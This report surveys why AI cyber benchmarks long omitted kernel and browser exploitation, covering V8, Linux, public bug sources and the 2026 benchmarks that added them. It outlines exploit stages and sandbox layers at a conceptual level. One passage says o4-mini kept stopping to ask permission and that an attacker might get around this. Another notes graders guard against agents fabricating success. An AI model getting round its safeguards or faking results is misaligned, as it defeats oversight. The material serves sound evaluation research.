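# The scarcity of kernel and browser exploitation tasks in AI cyber evaluations

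## How a software bug becomes a test task, and what is special about kernels and browsers

An AI cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system attacks or defends software. It is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to different models to compare their scores. In recent benchmarks the model works as an agent, meaning it can run commands, read the output and try again, for minutes or hours. Operating-system kernels and web browsers are among the most valuable targets because nearly every computer and phone runs both, and their makers defend them accordingly. But public benchmarks of AI hacking hardly included them until early 2026.

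A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone break a security rule, such as the rule that one user may not read another's files. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or small program that triggers the flaw, usually by causing a crash. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something forbidden. Benchmarks mostly use n-days, vulnerabilities that are already public and patched. (A zero-day has no patch yet.) N-days are safer to work with, and the patch shows the task builder where the flaw was. Real attackers use n-days too. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch-to-PoC*, a study of AI agents and Linux kernel bugs, that a fix often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, to get from the main Linux code to the versions people run. During that time, anyone can read the patch and attack machines that lack it.

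### Kernels and system calls

The kernel is the core program of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time, controls devices and enforces rules about which programs may read which files. An ordinary program can't do these things directly, so it makes a system call when it needs to open a file or send data over a network. The processor then switches from the program's code to the kernel's, and the kernel checks the request and carries it out with full privileges.

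An attacker who can already run an unprivileged program on the machine can therefore use system calls to attack the kernel. If the kernel mishandles an unusual sequence of calls, the program can corrupt kernel memory, and the attacker may gain administrator rights. This is called privilege escalation. Linux is especially exposed because its kernel is monolithic, meaning that file systems, networking and device drivers all run together with full privileges. Pu and colleagues point out that a single bug in any of them can compromise the entire system. They add that most kernel bugs take several system calls to trigger and often involve a race condition, where the outcome depends on the exact timing of two things that happen at once. A PoC for a kernel bug is thus usually a small program, whereas a PoC for an image viewer might be just a malformed picture.

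### Browsers, JavaScript engines and renderers

A browser runs code from strangers every time somebody opens a page. Most of that code is written in JavaScript, which the browser runs with its JavaScript engine. Chrome's engine, V8, is also used in Microsoft's Edge and in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, so *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) puts its reach at billions of devices. V8 also runs WebAssembly, a compact format into which developers can translate programs from other languages.

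Running JavaScript one instruction at a time is slow, so a just-in-time (JIT) compiler inside the engine turns frequently used code into machine code while the program is running. This machine code is fast because it relies on assumptions about its inputs. If a function has only ever received whole numbers, the compiler can produce a version that handles only whole numbers, with a quick check that sends anything else back to the slower code. If the compiler wrongly removes this check as unnecessary, the machine code can treat one kind of object as another and read or write memory that it should never touch.

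Bugs like this can be hard to spot because each line of the engine can look correct on its own. *The V8 Sandbox* (2025), a talk abstract from the Programming Conference, says that V8 vulnerabilities are rarely classic memory errors and are mostly subtle logic mistakes that give attackers unusually powerful and reliable exploits. It also reports that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the renderer, and that 60% of those vulnerabilities were in V8. These figures cover only detected attacks, but they explain why benchmark builders who want a browser target tend to pick V8.

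Chrome handles a web page in the renderer, a process (a separately running program with its own memory) that includes V8. Chrome and the operating system strip this process of most of its rights, so it cannot simply open the user's files, and this restriction is called the renderer sandbox. An attacker who takes over V8 controls the renderer but not yet the computer. One recent case is CVE-2026-11645, a V8 flaw that attackers were already using when Google patched it in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that a malicious page could run code of the attacker's choice, but only inside a sandbox.

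### The steps from a bug to forbidden privileges

Suppose Linux let programs attach short text labels to open files, and this feature had a bug. If one part of a program deletes a label while another part is reading it, the kernel frees the memory that held the label but keeps using it. This kind of bug is called a use-after-free.

The attacker first needs a program whose system calls reach the faulty label-deleting function. A grader, the program or judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded, can check this by recording which lines of the kernel ran.

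Next, with the right timing, the attacker's program makes the kernel access the freed memory and crash. A grader can check this proof of concept (PoC) by running it on both the vulnerable kernel and the patched one, and only the vulnerable kernel should crash.

A crash shows that something went wrong in memory, but the attacker did not choose what. The third achievement is an exploit primitive, a controlled ability such as reading or writing memory at a chosen place. The grader can test for this by hiding a random number in memory and requiring the AI to report it, which rules out a lucky guess or a false claim of success.

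The attacker then has to get past defences designed to make a primitive useless. This may mean finding out where code and data are in memory, or escaping a region that confines the damage. In practice this step overlaps with the previous one, because attackers often use a primitive that reads memory to find the missing addresses.

Last, the attacker runs code with privileges that the rules forbid. Evaluations commonly check for this with a flag, a secret string that only code with those privileges can read. The attempt succeeds if the attacker submits the correct string.

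Lee and Brumley divide the same path into 16 capabilities in five tiers and check each one separately. Their tiers are tailored to V8, so the most important division is between primitives that work only inside V8's protected memory region and those that work outside it.

Google's rewards for Chrome bugs roughly indicate how much the steps from bug to exploit differ in difficulty. In October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026), a memory corruption bug earned a base reward of $2,000, an uncontrolled write in the renderer up to $8,000, and a controlled write in the browser, network or GPU process up to $20,000 if a web page could trigger it. Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026) reported that in May Google was offering up to $250,000 for a full chain of exploits that ends in control of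 the browser process. The rewards reflect a bug's value to Google as well as its difficulty. They also change with the technology. In the same May update, Google dropped its special bonuses for running code in the renderer because, it said, AI had made such finds "almost routine".

### What the defences do

A mitigation is a defence that makes bugs harder to exploit without removing them. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data at random places in memory, so an attacker cannot know the addresses in advance. KASLR does the same for the kernel, whose location changes each time the machine boots.

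The V8 heap sandbox is a barrier inside the engine, meant to keep memory corruption within one large region. It replaces the raw memory addresses that V8's objects would otherwise contain with offsets into that region or references to entries in a table outside it. In Chromium's *V8 Sandbox*, the developers' own description, they assume that an attacker can already change anything inside the region, and aim to protect the rest of the process.

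The heap sandbox is easily confused with the renderer sandbox. The heap sandbox sits inside the renderer process and protects the memory around V8, while the renderer sandbox surrounds the whole process and protects the computer. A typical attack on Chrome that starts in V8 has to get through both. The slides of OffensiveCon's *the v8 heap sandbox* (2024) show this as a chain of three bugs, in V8, the V8 sandbox and Chrome's outer sandbox. The heap sandbox is fairly new. When the V8 team added it to Chrome's reward programme, with Chrome 123, they still compared it to a "beta" release and listed work needed before it could count as a strong boundary.

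Switching off user namespaces, a Linux feature, is also a defence. A user namespace gives a process a private environment in which it counts as the administrator. This is useful for containers, the isolated packages in which much server software runs. But even in its private environment, a process with these powers can reach parts of the kernel that are normally closed to it, and some of those parts have bugs.

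Sanitizers are checks that developers add when they build a program for testing. They report a memory error the moment it happens; the kernel's version is KASAN. They are ideal for confirming a crash, but they stop the program at the first error, before an exploit can work. For *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) therefore had to rebuild every ordinary program in their benchmark with the sanitizers off.

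### Where the bugs come from

Almost all benchmark builders take kernel and browser bugs from public collections rather than finding new ones. Google runs most of these collections, and each supplies something different.

The largest source of bug reports for the kernel is syzbot, a service that continuously fuzzes Linux by making huge numbers of semi-random system calls until something breaks. Google's documentation describes how it emails each finding to the kernel developers and tracks it on a public dashboard until the fix has reached every branch under test. By late 2023 it had published more than 10,000 findings in Linux, according to Linux Plumbers Conference's *Syzbot* (2023). Each report contains the kernel's error message, a trace of the function calls that led to it, and the kernel build. Many reports also link to a reproducer, a short C program that triggers the crash again, as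 in the sample report in Linux Plumbers Conference's *syzbot automated kernel testing*. A reproducer is a ready-made proof of concept (PoC). But syzbot looks for crashes, and its reports don't establish that a crash can be exploited.

Google's kernelCTF programme provides kernel bugs that researchers have already shown to be exploitable. CTF stands for "capture the flag", a hacking contest in which entrants prove success by obtaining a secret string. The programme pays researchers who break into Linux systems that Google has set up for the purpose. One runs a recent long-term-support kernel, one adds experimental mitigations, and some use the kernel configuration of Google's own cloud. Entrants must capture the flag and then publish the exploit with a step-by-step write-up. An older version of the rules paid extra for exploits that didn't use user namespaces. Pu and colleagues found only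 116 kernelCTF cases released before late November 2025, compared with syzbot's thousands, and since the solutions are public, a model may have seen some of them in training.

Browser bugs come mainly from the Chromium issue tracker, the public database for the open-source project behind Chrome. Some entries come from ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing system for Chrome and other software, and some from people. The test inputs that ClusterFuzz generates are private, so Wang and colleagues recovered PoCs from the small regression tests that V8's developers added with each fix. Human reporters often attach a PoC themselves, and they have good reason to, since Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* warns that a report without a demonstration may earn less or nothing. It also asks for an explanation of how a web page or a compromised renderer could reach the bug. The newest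 entries are generally unavailable because Google may keep the details private until most users have the update, but it eventually releases all reported Chrome vulnerabilities, according to its *Expanding Transparency*.

v8CTF, which Google launched in October 2023, is the counterpart of kernelCTF for the V8 engine. Entrants exploit the version of V8 that Google has deployed on its contest server. Google's launch post, *Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud* (2023), opened the programme to n-days that somebody else had found. The first valid exploit for a given bug earns $10,000, a figure that Lee and Brumley still gave in May 2026. Entrants also have to check that nobody has already submitted an exploit for the deployed version, according to the rules quoted at the launch in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Bug Bounty Program Expands to Chrome V8, Google Cloud*. Help Net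 Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM* reported that exploits had to run in under five minutes on average and succeed at least 80% of the time. v8CTF has been useful to benchmark builders mostly as a standard for comparison, because it defines what professionals must deliver to get paid.

### The parts of a task

None of these collections is a benchmark yet. An exploitation task needs a vulnerable build of the software, information for the agent, tools, a limit on effort, and a grader. Three projects from 2026 provide these parts in quite different ways. The first requires only a proof of concept (PoC), while the other two require exploits.

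| Part | Pu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Lee and Brumley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable build | Linux one commit before the fix, with KASAN on | An ordinary program, V8 or Linux, with chosen defences on or off | V8 at the vulnerable commit, with its normal defences on |
| Information | The patch | Source code, a description and a PoC; no patch by default | Source code, a description and the patch; no PoC |
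| Tools | Code browsing, control of a virtual machine, a debugger | A standard coding agent and a remote target that it can reset | A shell, file access and a call to the grader |
| Effort limit | 10 hours | 2 hours | 300 turns |
| Grader | A script that looks for a kernel crash | A flag, then an AI judge that checks which bug the agent used | Automatic checks for 16 capabilities |

Scores from such different set-ups are not comparable, even when two projects use the same bug. The effort limit alone can change a ranking. Lee and Brumley object to time limits because they penalise a model when its provider is slow, and to spending limits because prices differ about tenfold between models. They limit the number of turns instead, where one turn is a round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Turn limits are probably the fairest of the three, though they favour models that think for a long time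 before each step.

The invented label bug could become a test task as follows. Syzbot triggers the bug and posts a report with a KASAN message about a use-after-free, a trace that ends in the label-deleting function, the details of the kernel build and a C reproducer. A developer fixes the bug some weeks later. A benchmark builder takes the source code from just before the fix, compiles it without KASAN and starts the kernel in a virtual machine (a simulated computer). The builder then confirms that the reproducer still triggers the bug, which may take several attempts because the bug depends on timing. Finally, the builder stores a new flag on a disk that is readable only with kernel privileges.

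The agent receives the source code, the compiled kernel, the reproducer and a two-sentence description of the flaw. It has an ordinary user's account on the virtual machine, a compiler, a debugger and two hours. When the time is up, the grader compares the string the agent submitted with the flag. Unless the builder has added checks for intermediate steps, an agent that learned to read kernel memory but got no further scores zero, the same as one that never caused a crash. The agent also passes if it gets the flag through a different bug in the same old kernel, unless a person or program reviews the record of what it did.

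## 2024 and 2025: the first AI hacking benchmarks leave kernels and browsers out

Researchers built thousands of security tasks for AI in 2024 and 2025, but hardly any resembled the label bug. Wang, Schiller and colleagues compared ExploitGym with eleven earlier benchmarks and sorted them all by target: contest puzzles, user programs (ordinary software that runs outside the kernel, from image viewers to web servers), browsers and kernels. They listed none of the eleven under browsers or kernels.

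| Benchmark | Target | Tasks | Asks for an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF | Contest puzzles | 200 | Yes |
| Cybench | Contest puzzles | 40 | Yes |
| CVE-Bench | User programs | 40 | Yes |
| BountyBench | User programs | 40 | Yes |
| CyberGym | User programs | 1,507 | No |
| SEC-bench | User programs | 200 | No |
| PatchAgent | User programs | 178 | No |
| SeCodePLT | User programs | 1,658 | No |
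| BaxBench | User programs | 392 | No |
| SecRepoBench | User programs | 318 | No |
| SecureAgentBench | User programs | 105 | No |

The eleven benchmarks contain 4,678 tasks. Only 320 come from benchmarks that require exploits, and 240 of those are capture-the-flag puzzles, whose designers plant a flaw in a fairly small program. The remaining 80, under 2% of the total, come from benchmarks that test exploitation on real software. The other seven benchmarks test related skills, such as reproducing a crash, writing a patch or writing secure code.

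These labels are coarse. A contest puzzle about a toy kernel would still be labeled a contest puzzle, and some user programs supply parts of browsers. CyberGym, for example, includes bugs from FFmpeg, a video library that Chrome also uses. But CyberGym can't include the Linux kernel, which has more than 20 million lines of code. The largest codebase reported in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has about 7.4 million.

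### Where the tasks came from

Most of this imbalance comes from one convenient source of bugs, a free Google service called OSS-Fuzz that fuzzes open-source software. By June 2024 it had helped fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,200 projects, according to Google (2024). Each project has a build recipe and at least one harness, a small program that passes a string of bytes to part of the project's code. The fuzzer keeps changing the bytes until a sanitizer detects an error, and OSS-Fuzz saves the input that caused it.

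A benchmark builder then needs the patch. OSS-Fuzz updates its projects daily and reruns the saved input on each new version. When the input stops causing a crash, the fix must be among the last day's changes. Wang, Shi and colleagues searched those changes for the first one that stopped the crash. This gave them the program just before and just after the fix, the patch, and a working proof of concept (PoC).

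CyberGym adapts 1,368 of its 1,507 tasks from ARVO, an earlier dataset that had already packaged OSS-Fuzz bugs so that other people could rebuild the programs and repeat the crashes. The other 139 tasks come from more recent bugs. A language model turned the developer's note on each fix into a short description, usually about two dozen words long, and the results were checked by hand. CyberGym leaves out bugs whose notes were too vague or whose crashes couldn't be repeated.

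In the main version of the test, the agent gets the description and the unpatched source code, and has to write an input that triggers the bug. It can send attempts to a container that holds the vulnerable program, read the error messages and try again. The grader then runs the final input on both versions of the program, and the input should crash only the unpatched one. CyberGym also counts an input that crashes the patched version as a separate kind of success, because it reveals either a different bug or a flaw in the fix. Grading requires no human judgment, and the grader only has to monitor one process.

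SEC-bench automated more of the process, using AI agents to set up the software, reproduce each vulnerability and write a reference patch, at a cost of $0.87 per task.

A kernel doesn't fit this scheme. Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a vulnerable kernel needs its own virtual machine. A kernel PoC is usually a program, whereas an OSS-Fuzz harness takes a string of bytes. A kernel crash can also take down the whole virtual machine, including any checking program inside it.

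V8 fits better in principle. It can run as a single process in a container and takes a JavaScript file as input, which is how Wang, Schiller and colleagues eventually tested it. But ClusterFuzz's inputs were private, so nobody could adapt V8 bugs in bulk as CyberGym had adapted ARVO's.

### The AI Cyber Challenge tries Linux and drops it

One large project, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), did try to include a kernel. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the two-year contest, which had $29.5 million in prizes. Teams built systems that had to find and fix bugs in open-source software without human help. For the semi-final in August 2024, the organisers planted bugs in five projects: Jenkins, Nginx, SQLite3, Apache Tika and the Linux kernel (DARPA, 2024).

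Linux was the first challenge the organisers revealed, in March 2024. Their example was a real flaw from 2021 in the kernel's networking code, where a missing check on a message's size let data overflow its buffer. Team Atlanta, one of the entrants, at first expected to have to work out which of the kernel's 400-odd system calls to use, and in what order. In April the organisers supplied a harness that turned a string of bytes into one of two kinds of network message. This greatly narrowed the search, but each system then had to figure out how the harness worked before it could reach the kernel. By June the organisers had moved the ordinary C programs and the Java programs to standard fuzzing harnesses, but the kernel kept its special one.

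Google, which helped to design the contest, tried out the kernel example. Its engineers found ordinary programs "straightforward" to fuzz because the contest used the same interface as OSS-Fuzz, but the kernel was "trickier". Google's kernel fuzzer, Syzkaller, couldn't be used because it makes system calls all over the kernel, and the contest accepted only bytes fed through the harness. So the engineers adapted AFL, a fuzzer meant for ordinary programs. They ran the kernel in a virtual machine and, after every input, checked which parts of it had run and whether its log contained a KASAN report. They also had to clean up after the harness, which left files open on every run and would soon have hit the system's limit. Even so, hours of fuzzing didn't easily find the bug unless the engineers started with inputs close to one that triggers it.

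The semi-final results for Linux were poor, though accounts disagree about how poor. Team Atlanta, which had put most of its engineering effort into the kernel, wrote shortly afterwards that no team's system had worked properly on it. But lkmidas (2025), who belonged to the kernel fuzzing group of a rival team, 42-b3yond-6ug, says in *Two-year Recap* that 42-b3yond-6ug found a bug in the Linux challenge and was the only team to do so. DARPA announced discoveries in all five projects, which supports lkmidas's account.

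DARPA also reported successful patches in only four of the five and didn't name the fifth, which was probably Linux. Wheeler (2024), who had looked at the public results dashboard, wrote on a security mailing list that the systems had fixed many bugs in Nginx and a few in most other projects, but "struggled with the Linux kernel". The contest also didn't require anyone to exploit the kernel, so when Pu and colleagues say that a single team "solved" the kernel challenge, they seem to mean that the team made the kernel crash.

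The organisers dropped the kernel before the 2025 final. Lkmidas recalls that they had begun with plans for many programming languages and had already narrowed them "after many considerations and rounds of feedback". *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the organisers' own documents, gives the closest thing to an official reason for dropping the kernel. It says that preparing each project for the semi-final had taken a lot of engineering, and that the organisers saved this work in the final by building every challenge on OSS-Fuzz. It gives this as a general reason and doesn't single out Linux.

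DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) limited the final to vulnerabilities in C and Java. Linux could have stayed in under that limit, since it is mostly C. But the guide also required harnesses in the style of libFuzzer, OSS-Fuzz's standard fuzzer, which repeatedly calls a function inside one ordinary process. It defined a vulnerability as something that "enables a harness-reachable crash". A kernel could meet that definition only with custom tooling like that Google had needed for the example.

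Time probably mattered too. After the semi-final, Team Atlanta asked the organisers to allow more time for complex projects, because Linux takes so long to build, boot and search for the change that introduced a bug. Lkmidas remembers each semi-final project getting about four hours. Zhang and colleagues found that no scored project in the final took much more than eight minutes to build.

The organisers still included one kernel, FreeRTOS, a small operating system for devices such as sensors. But they gave it no harness, and teams couldn't score points on it.

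The exclusion therefore reflects the cost of running a contest at least as much as the ability of the AI systems. It also changed what people worked on. Lkmidas had spent the semi-final preparing inputs for kernel fuzzing and moved to other parts of the team's system once there was no kernel to fuzz. After the contest, the team returned to kernel work. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, reports that an expanded version of the system found twelve vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components.

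The contest's detection rates are easy to misread for the same reason. The systems found 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities (37%) in the semi-final, according to lkmidas, and 54 of 70 known vulnerabilities (77%) in the final, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The systems had surely improved in a year, but the final also no longer included the hardest project, and lkmidas says the semi-final budgets had been hundreds of times smaller. Much of the final didn't need AI. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on 63 of the planted bugs, it found 34, including 30 of the 40 in C programs.

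### One success in five

The other early evidence about kernels comes from only five cases. Sapia and Böhme (2026), in *Scaling Security Testing by Addressing the Reachability Gap*, studied whether an AI agent could produce inputs that make a program run a chosen piece of code. This is only the first step towards an exploit, before any crash. Pu and colleagues report that their system, ReachabilityAgent, succeeded in one of the five kernel cases, and that the failures were attributed to the "inherent complexity of the target code".

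That may be right, but five cases are too few to tell, since one success in five is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. Other kernel work in this period was mostly defensive. For example, kGym and *kAgent* (2025) tested whether models could repair kernel crashes.

### What the scores could support

The first scores on the user-program benchmarks were low. In the 2025 version of CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the OpenHands agent framework did best, reproducing 11.9% of the vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% in the same framework. All nine models together reproduced 18.6%, so they often solved different tasks. On SEC-bench, the best agents produced a working PoC for at most 18.0% of the vulnerabilities and a working patch for at most 34.0%.

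Those numbers are now out of date. In May 2026, Wang, Schiller and colleagues wrote that frontier models performed strongly on many of the earlier benchmarks, and gave this as one reason for building a benchmark about exploitation.

Even the 2025 scores were closer to a lower bound on the models' abilities than an upper bound. For CyberGym, Wang, Shi and colleagues limited spending to about $2 per task when they compared agent frameworks, and they switched off the models' extended thinking in most runs to save money. On a sample of 300 tasks, switching it back on added two or three percentage points for the two models they tried. Another model, o4-mini, did badly largely because it kept stopping to ask the user for permission, which they suspected was due to its safety training. Its score therefore reflected this habit as much as its skill, and an attacker might be able to get around the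 habit.

CyberGym tests a useful skill. In a typical task, the agent has to find the relevant part of about 390,000 lines of code and work out an input that reaches it from the program's entry point. Some of the agents' inputs also crashed the newest versions of the software, which led to the discovery of 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Models that failed about nine in ten tasks could still find new bugs in real programs, so a low score gave the maintainers of those programs little reassurance.

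But a high score on CyberGym wouldn't have shown that a model could exploit the bugs it found. The programs run with sanitizers on, so an agent never gets to try the later steps of an exploit. Many of the bugs would also be of limited use in one. About 41% of the crashes are reads past the end of a block of memory or from a wild address, which can leak data but don't by themselves let an attacker change anything.

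The contest puzzles did require a complete exploit, usually with a flag as proof, but only against small programs designed to be solvable. None of these benchmarks tested whether a model could get through a browser's layered sandboxes or exploit a kernel bug that depends on timing. Someone in 2025 who saw a model score well on both the puzzles and CyberGym could therefore only guess whether it could break into Chrome or Linux.

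It was just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that models lacked an ability because no benchmark tested it. Pu and colleagues took the AIxCC and ReachabilityAgent results as a sign that language models were "not yet powerful enough" for the kernel, but their own experiments showed otherwise. By October 2026, *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) had reported around 200 unique Linux kernel crashes found with the help of language models. More than 20 of the bugs had CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities, and disclosure of the rest was still under way.

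## Why kernel and browser bugs are hard to build and to repeat

Syzbot alone had published thousands of kernel bugs by 2025, so a lack of material doesn't explain why the early benchmarks left kernels out. Much of the difficulty lay in turning a bug report into a task. The builder has to recreate an old version of the software, show that the bug still happens in it, and make sure that an exploit that passes today would also pass next month. Each step causes trouble even with ordinary programs, and much more with kernels and browsers.

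### Old software stops building

A builder needs a program's source code as well as a compiler, other people's libraries and the servers from which the build script downloads files. All but the source code keep changing after the bug report, a problem called dependency drift. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2024) found in *ARVO* that 63% of the old, vulnerable versions they tried from OSS-Fuzz no longer built with existing methods. They automated repairs for the common causes and reproduced the crashes for 81% of the bugs. The resulting dataset, which supplies most CyberGym tasks, still needs a few hours of maintenance each season to redirect dead links. An earlier team that they cite spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 vulnerabilities by hand, or almost ten hours each.

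Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench, their V8 benchmark, to withstand this drift. Their script takes a bug's identifier, looks up the vulnerable version and the fix in Chromium's records, notes which lines the fix changed, and writes the instructions for building a container image. The image holds V8's source code at the vulnerable version, which the agent can edit and recompile. It also holds nine finished builds of the engine, and the grader uses only these, so the agent's changes to its own copy don't affect the result.

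Five of the nine builds in the image contain the bug. Four of them are release and debug builds, each with and without a sanitizer, and the fifth records which lines of code ran. The other four builds are release and debug builds of the fixed version, also with and without a sanitizer. A release build is the kind that Chrome's users run. A debug build has extra internal checks, which often catch a mistake before it does visible damage.

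Several builds are necessary because a bug may show up in one and not in another. Wang and colleagues describe a five-line PoC that fails an internal check in V8's debug build but causes only an ordinary JavaScript error in the release build. A builder who tried only the release build would have discarded the bug, yet an agent later turned it into a working exploit for that build, with the main defences off.

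Each ExploitBench image is about 80 GB uncompressed. Storing all the images unpacked at once, one for each of the 41 bugs, would take about 3.3 TB, minus any data they share. Lee and Brumley put the grading tools in the image's top layer, so they can reword the prompt without recompiling V8.

An image preserves its contents, but somebody may want to rebuild it later, for example to change a defence. Lee and Brumley therefore fixed the date of everything in it. They identified the base operating system by a digital fingerprint and took its packages from Debian's archive of past versions, as they stood on a chosen day. They also pinned V8's build tools and every library V8 lists as a dependency to the date of the original experiment. They write that otherwise an exploit that works today may not work tomorrow, and the bug itself may show up differently.

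ExploitGym reports that its images install whatever packages are current at build time. Two labs that built it half a year apart could therefore be attacking slightly different targets. The difference probably matters little for a crash, but it could matter for an exploit that relies on exact distances between things in memory.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses AI coding agents to reproduce bugs, because doing it by hand for hundreds of bugs was infeasible. The benchmark covers V8, the Linux kernel and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. For each bug, an agent gets the original report, the proof of concept (PoC) and the expected type of error. It compiles the old version, runs the PoC, and keeps changing build options and library versions until the crash matches the report. Because an agent might fabricate a match, Lee and colleagues require it to save the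 real error output, and they check every finished task separately.

### Triggers that Google keeps private

A builder also needs a PoC, at least to check that the rebuilt software has the bug. But ClusterFuzz's test inputs are private, probably because anyone could use them to trigger the bugs in browsers that people haven't updated yet.

The regression tests that V8's developers add with their fixes can serve as a substitute, because a test written for a fix should trigger the bug in the version before it. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that finds the fix for each ClusterFuzz report and extracts its test. The program treats the version just before the fix, and any other version named in the report, as possibly vulnerable, and runs the test on a matching build of V8 to check whether the bug appears.

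Bug reports written by people often include a PoC but follow no fixed format, so Wang and colleagues searched the text for anything that looked like a V8 version and ran the PoC on that version. They used only reports from the period when the V8 heap sandbox was on by default, because switching it on in an older engine would not have been a fair test of the defence.

A developer writes a unit test to protect the fix and has no reason to show how much harm the bug could do, so a PoC recovered from the test may be a poor starting point for an exploit. Recovering PoCs this way also excludes any bug that was fixed without a test.

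Unit tests cause a different problem in ExploitBench, where the agent gets the fix but is supposed to work out the PoC itself. Many fixes include a test that already does some of this work. Lee and Brumley considered removing the tests by hand but decided it was cleaner to leave each fix whole. As a result, they put little weight on whether a model reaches the faulty code.

### The parts of a kernel task

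A kernel task needs four parts that fit together:

- The kernel image is the compiled kernel.
- The configuration file lists which of Linux's thousands of optional features went into the image. A bug in an optional feature doesn't exist in a kernel built without it.
- The root filesystem holds the files and programs that the machine has once the kernel has started, such as the command shell.
- The virtual machine supplies simulated processors, memory and disks.

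If any of these differs from what the bug's reporter used, the kernel may not start, or it may start and never show the bug.

kernelCTF publishes the image, the source version, the configuration and a root filesystem. Syzbot publishes an image and a configuration with each report. Wang and colleagues ran syzbot's kernels with kernelCTF's root filesystem and had to check that each reproducer still worked in the new combination. kernelCTF's bugs needed a different kind of preparation because they come with complete exploits, which would give away the answer. People and an AI agent worked together to cut each exploit down to a small program that triggers the bug and does nothing else.

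Pu and colleagues built every kernel the same way, with a single compiler version and the configuration that syzbot uses. This is much less work than matching each bug's original set-up, but it can make the test itself faulty. Their agent never succeeded on some bugs in any experiment, and they studied the 13 of these that had a public write-up. In three of the 13, nearly a quarter, the problem was the environment, such as a difference in configuration, so those failures are weak evidence about the model's ability.

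Compiling kernels also takes time, and some evaluations have to do it repeatedly. *KGym* (2024), the crash-repair platform, specifies each bug by its kernel version, configuration file, reproducer and crash report. It compiled the whole kernel from scratch for every patch a model proposed, even if the patch changed a single file. *kAgent* added a cache that reuses earlier work, and a machine with 8 virtual processors then did about as well as one with 88. *KGym* also runs only on Google's cloud. According to *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025), that makes it easy to scale up but impossible to run on local machines, where computing is far cheaper.

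Windows kernels are even harder to share. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces KEX-bench, a benchmark with 25 Linux and 20 Windows tasks. For each Linux vulnerability, a container compiles a custom kernel with the necessary features switched on. Outsiders can't compile the Windows kernel, so each Windows task uses the version from before Microsoft's security update. A second virtual machine runs a debugger that monitors the one running Windows.

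The Windows licence doesn't allow Jang and colleagues to share these images, so they published scripts that people with the right to use Windows can run to build the images themselves. Repeating the Windows tests in a few years will therefore depend on the old versions of Windows still being available.

Jang and colleagues made all 45 KEX-bench tasks by hand. When they asked an AI agent to turn published Linux exploits into tasks, it matched fewer than half of the human-built ones. SEC-bench Pro's agents succeeded at a simpler job, which was to reproduce a known crash. The KEX-bench agent also had to decide what each task should require.

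### How many bugs survive

Most projects started with many more bugs than they ended up with.

| Bugs | Candidates | Kept | What a bug needed to stay in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, V8 | 403 | 185 (46%) | A PoC that triggers it in a rebuilt V8 |
| Lee and colleagues, V8 | 450 | 103 (23%) | A PoC and a fix, a cause inside the engine, and a crash that the fix stops |
| Pu and colleagues, kernelCTF | 116 | 100 (86%) | A fix in the main Linux code and a kernel that starts |
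| Pu and colleagues, older syzbot bugs | 100 | 85 (85%) | A kernel that builds and starts |

The teams selected and checked bugs differently, so their figures don't establish that V8 bugs are harder to rebuild than kernel bugs. Lee and colleagues started from serious security reports of all kinds, including those with no PoC. Wang and colleagues began counting only after they had a PoC and a fix. Pu and colleagues kept a bug if the kernel started, without first checking that the bug would appear in it, which is probably how the three faulty environments got through. A stricter check would have lowered Pu and colleagues' figures.

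Intermittent bugs are also more likely to drop out than others. This filtering starts before anyone builds a benchmark. ClusterFuzz usually reports a crash it can't reproduce only if the crash keeps occurring. Even after that filter, *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) classed 3,139 of 23,907 bugs (13%) as flaky, meaning that the saved input didn't reliably reproduce them. These bugs were in ordinary programs, and the count was conservative because developers don't always complain when they can't reproduce a crash.

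Kernel benchmarks built from syzbot reports similarly lean towards bugs that are easy to repeat. Pu and colleagues point out that syzbot's reproducible bugs exclude many that depend on complicated timing or on a long build-up of earlier events. Syzbot could find only three of their 100 kernelCTF bugs, and their agent did better on syzbot's bugs than on kernelCTF's.

Of the 100 kernelCTF bugs, 24 involve a race condition, and researchers exploited all 24 for a reward. A benchmark that left out race conditions would miss about a quarter of what these professionals do. Attackers also prefer repeatable bugs, which may make the bias somewhat less harmful.

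### Why the same program works only some of the time

Even after the builder has everything in place, an exploit for the label bug described earlier can fail. The kernel keeps a shared pool of memory, called the heap, for the objects it creates on behalf of every program. When it frees a label, the space goes back into the pool and may soon hold something else. The exploit depends on what ends up there, but the attacker can't control the other programs using the pool at the same time. Wang and colleagues list this noise first among their reasons kernel exploitation is harder than attacking an ordinary program, which has its heap to itself.

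The label bug is also a race. The attacker can start the part of the program that deletes the label and the part that reads it, but can't fully control when the processor runs each one. In two of the 13 failures Pu and colleagues studied, the agent couldn't hit the short window when the bug occurs. Overall, their agent succeeded less than half as often on races as on other bugs.

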